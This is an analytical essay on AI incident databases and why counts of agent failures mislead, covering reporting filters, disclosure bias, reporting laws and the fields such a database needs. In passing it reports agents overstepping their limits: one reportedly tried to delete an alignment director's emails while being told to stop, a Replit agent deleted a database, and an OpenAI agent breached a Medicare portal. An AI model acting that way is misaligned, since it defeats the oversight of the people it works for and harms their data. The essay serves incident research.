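| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system | Incident numbers up to 1,828 in mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | 905 in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene |

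The OECD monitor's total is so much larger partly because of how it counts. It links articles only within a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to a story a week later, the monitor may record a second event. It also includes trend pieces that discuss many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing the trend pieces and duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

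A single record in AIID can represent thousands of people. The same search of AIID returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two records accounted for almost all of that increase, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Even a correct count of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, from usage data and figures published by OpenAI, that US conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply one company's figures to the whole industry.

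*Whose Risks Count?* pools all three databases, screens the OECD entries for actual harm and merges duplicates. This leaves 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 appear only in the OECD monitor. Few records in such databases concern agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) puts 11 of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI alignment director who was telling it to stop. Others, such as a ransomware attack run with a language model, are crimes committed with AI rather than agent failures.

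### Counts follow the people who look

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common, but 80% of the first kind and 50% of the second get past each filter. Then 26% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second would reach the database, so the first would look 17 times as common. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater easily passes all six filters, but nobody may notice when an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong client.

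Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024, seven submitters accounted for over 70% of AIID's incidents, and the editor Daniel Atherton alone for 23%. About 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, more than are in the group for agentic systems. Reports of faked videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backward. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

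The same caution applies to the database's growth. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* by Atherton (2026) lists 108 new incidents for the three months to the end of January, or 36 a month. From August to mid-November, the incident numbers rose by about 60 a month. Some of this increase is probably due to more failures as more people use AI, but an unknown part comes from work on older cases. The dates are also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* found a median gap of 117 days between the date under which a database lists a case and the date the harm began, so a graph of listed dates can put many failures in the wrong quarter.

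Ordinary software shows, on a much larger scale, how searching affects the number of flaws recorded. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. The models are probably finding flaws that were already there, since Microsoft's software is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month. The surge still matters for security, because the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has grown about as fast as the number recorded.

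Disclosure by developers has a similar effect on comparisons between companies. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In a ranking by published cases, OpenAI would look worse than a company that had published nothing, regardless of how either company's agents had behaved. Disclosure can also come late. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

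Companies also decide which reports they want to receive. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, but hallucination, in which a model makes things up, in only 17%. Researchers have less reason to report flaws that a vendor has ruled out of scope, so a catalog of disclosures will probably contain too few of them.

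### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry covers agents specifically. For the September 2026 edition, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and press reports, and found 602 candidates. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

In 336 of these records, a generative AI system itself took the action. In most of the others, an attacker targeted the AI, a person acted on its output, or the system was not generative. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involved harm to a real party. That percentage depends on how events become public, so it can't be used as the share of agent failures that cause harm. The table covers all 487 records.

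| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone observed an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a flaw responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Researchers' demonstrations seldom hurt anyone, and news outlets seldom report harmless accidents. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of recorded incidents that caused real harm would fall even if agents were no safer.

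The 24% also depends on a few prolific publishers. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. The ten largest sources together supplied about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harmful cases. Without them, 67 of the remaining 166 records involve harm, or 40%. The ordinary 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, which doesn't reflect how much the figure changes when these sources are removed. The 40% describes only what the smaller sources chose to publish, so it isn't a corrected estimate.

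Kumar and colleagues refuse to use the registry to estimate incidence or prevalence, or to measure a vendor's risk or a safeguard's effectiveness. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect what they collected and how they classified it. An alarming failure rate would presumably help sales, so I think their refusal to estimate one makes their account more credible. Their classifications could still be wrong, because one curator decided the original labels and the second reviewer could see them while checking.

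The registry can reveal gaps in safety tests even without a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in each of which an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, so a developer who relied on that benchmark alone would never test for a failure like Replit's.

### Autonomy and harm

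Among the same 336 records, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants, which act within a task the user is directing, and 54% for fully autonomous agents. Splitting the records by how they became public changes this pattern, so the gap alone is not good evidence that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous.

| How the event became public | Assistants: harmful cases | Fully autonomous agents: harmful cases |
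| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed in the wild, or failed without an attacker | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosed flaw or research demonstration | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Assistants and fully autonomous agents differ much less within each of the first two rows than in the last row. The gap in the last row is large mainly because 92% of assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 44% of records on fully autonomous agents. If assistants had the same mix of records as fully autonomous agents, their share would be about 49%, but this estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only seven assistant records in the first row. In a similar calculation on the full registry, Kumar and colleagues got 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

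However, this doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, the registry will contain more accidents involving them, and adjusting for the mix of records will hide that effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many runs each kind of agent made, or compare agents that differ only in autonomy.

Kumar and colleagues classify autonomy by what the agent did in the event, not by what the product normally allows. An agent that takes several drastic steps without asking is therefore classed as more autonomous because of the failure. The number of products advertised at each level of autonomy would be the wrong denominator for calculating failure rates from these records.

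### An index of incidents and use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, a kind of measure that Kumar and colleagues avoid. They could not calculate a rate from public data, so they asked whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use.

Their incident index combines AIID's cases involving generative AI, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those on banned accounts and content moderation. Their usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. They divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results within each index. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to use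 had fallen by about 80% since 2023.

Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. This is a good test of whether one odd series drives the result, but it can't detect an error that most of the series share.

They also argue about the direction of each bias:

- As AI attracts more attention, journalists report more of its failures. This inflates the later incident counts, so the true decline would be steeper.
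- As AI becomes routine, each failure attracts less coverage. This lowers the later counts, so the true decline would be smaller. Trout and colleagues suspect that this effect heavily outweighs the first.
- Companies that invest in detection find more violations, and their figures include harms they prevented. This again inflates the later counts.

The second bias is the most worrying for their conclusion, because the whole decline would disappear if the share of incidents that enter the index had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is quite possible for AIID, whose recorded incidents roughly doubled while companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold. Because so few people submit most of the cases, the database could hardly have grown 25-fold even if the number of failures had.

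The fairest comparison in the paper uses only OpenAI's data. From 2024 to 2025, the company's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Even this ratio reflects changes in both users' behavior and how hard OpenAI looked for violations.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index is a weak measure of what they want to know, and that three years of data can't establish a trend. I accept their narrower finding that recorded incidents have grown more slowly than use, but it is weak evidence about agents because most of the data are about consumer chatbots. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, presumably wants a market for agent insurance, although Trout and colleagues also warn that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe.

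The OECD measures incidents as a share of all the AI-related events that its monitor detects in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents has increased while this share has remained stable, but according to the OECD's website the share has fallen. Either way, a month with many product launches would lower the share even if just as many failures occurred. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) more cautiously treats the data as a record of which themes the media cover.

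### Can the databases' overlap reveal unreported incidents?

When several databases cover the same period, capture-recapture can use their overlap to estimate how many failures they all missed, but only among failures that could have entered them. Suppose agents cause 10,000 harmful failures in a year, and 1,000 of them appear in the news. Two databases that draw only on the news each record 600 of the 1,000, independently of each other, and have 360 in common. Capture-recapture then gives a total of 1,000, the number in the news. The other 9,000 could not have entered either database, so the overlap contains no information about them.

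Copying between databases makes the estimate worse. If the second database also takes 120 cases from the first, the estimate falls to 900. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same sources. Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases to build their registry, and they reject using its duplicates to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

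Missed matches between records inflate the estimate, which is the opposite of the error from shared sources. *Whose Risks Count?* first joins records that cite the same article or the same AIID number, which are the cases where the databases' entries are least likely to be independent. A language model then groups the remaining records, with an instruction to keep them apart when unsure. That instruction makes sense for a catalog, because a wrong merge erases an incident, but it makes missed matches more likely. Nobody knows whether missed matches bias the estimate more or less than shared sources do.

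A useful second list would have to come from outside the news, for example from a random sample of companies' logs. Financial filings include too few incidents to serve as that list. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in their filings. These filings cover what matters to investors, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how many incidents companies hide.

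### Duties to report

A law can require companies to report incidents that they would rather keep quiet. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not require anyone to combine or publish these reports. In November, *Whose Risks Count?* still described the reports on high-risk systems as going to authorities and not to the public.

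California's SB 53 applies to only a handful of frontier developers. It covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. New York has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI. Replit's database deletion would probably have fallen outside the EU rules, because a coding agent isn't an obvious high-risk system, and outside California's, because losing a business database isn't a catastrophe.

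A duty to report reduces one source of selection, the company's choice about whether to disclose an incident it knows about. A common legal definition can also make reports from different companies easier to compare. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Suppose companies notice a third of their agents' failures, and a new law raises the share of those they report from 10% to 90%. The authorities would then receive reports of 30% of all failures instead of about 3%. The number of reports would rise ninefold in the first year, and someone who didn't know about the law might think that agents had become more dangerous.

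Statements made under a legal duty can also be vague. Companies that file with the SEC can be liable for misleading investors, but *Whose Risks Count?* notes that Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that this risk had already materialized.

A regulator could do more than an outside database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators could ensure that developers analyze the causes of incidents in comparable ways. If regulators also required each developer to report how many times its agents had run, they could calculate reported incidents per run, although this rate would still depend on how well each developer monitors its agents.

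### What a database should record

Most of the problems above come from missing information about how a record came to exist. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares the forms used by several reporting systems, which differ even in scope. MITRE ATLAS, for example, collects adversarial incidents, so it has no obvious place for a report of an agent that deletes a database by itself. An incident database used to estimate how often agents fail should have at least these fields.

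| Field | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | Whether the record covers a flaw, a single event or a whole campaign, and how many agents, organizations and people it affected |
| Exposure | How many runs, users or months of use the same agent had, with the same version and permissions |
| Route of discovery | Who found the problem, how, and whether they were deliberately searching for such cases |
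| Scanner and version | The program, rules and language model behind any automated finding |
| Confirmation | Whether anyone reproduced the failure or checked the logs, and whether harm occurred or was only possible |
| Duplicate links | Every other record of the same event, and which record drew on which |
| Negative results | Failed attacks, safeguards that worked, and periods of use without an incident |

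If databases recorded how each case was found, an analyst could set aside the cases from Atherton's search in Kosovo, or compare developers using only failures that outsiders found. Editors should link duplicate reports and keep the original records instead of merging them. Otherwise, an analyst can't tell whether two people found a failure independently. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that connects new reports to incidents already in AIID, which could save editors much of the work.

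Leaving out negative results can make a failure rate look far too high. In an invented example, 20 companies each run their agents a million times, and three of them have one incident each. The overall rate is 3 incidents in 20 million runs, but if only those three companies report, it appears to be 3 in 3 million, nearly seven times too high.

Adding fields to an incident database doesn't help if its sources lack the information to fill them. Kumar and colleagues tried to record what tools each agent could use but had to enter "unknown" for all 487 records. For 390 records, they couldn't tell from their sources whether a safeguard had worked. News articles rarely contain such details, so the information would have to come from the companies that hold the logs.

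Insurers may be able to obtain some of the missing data. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database that includes private data from policyholders. An insurer also knows how many of its customers made no claim, which gives it the denominator that public databases lack. A rate calculated from this data would cover only insured companies and the losses they could claim for.
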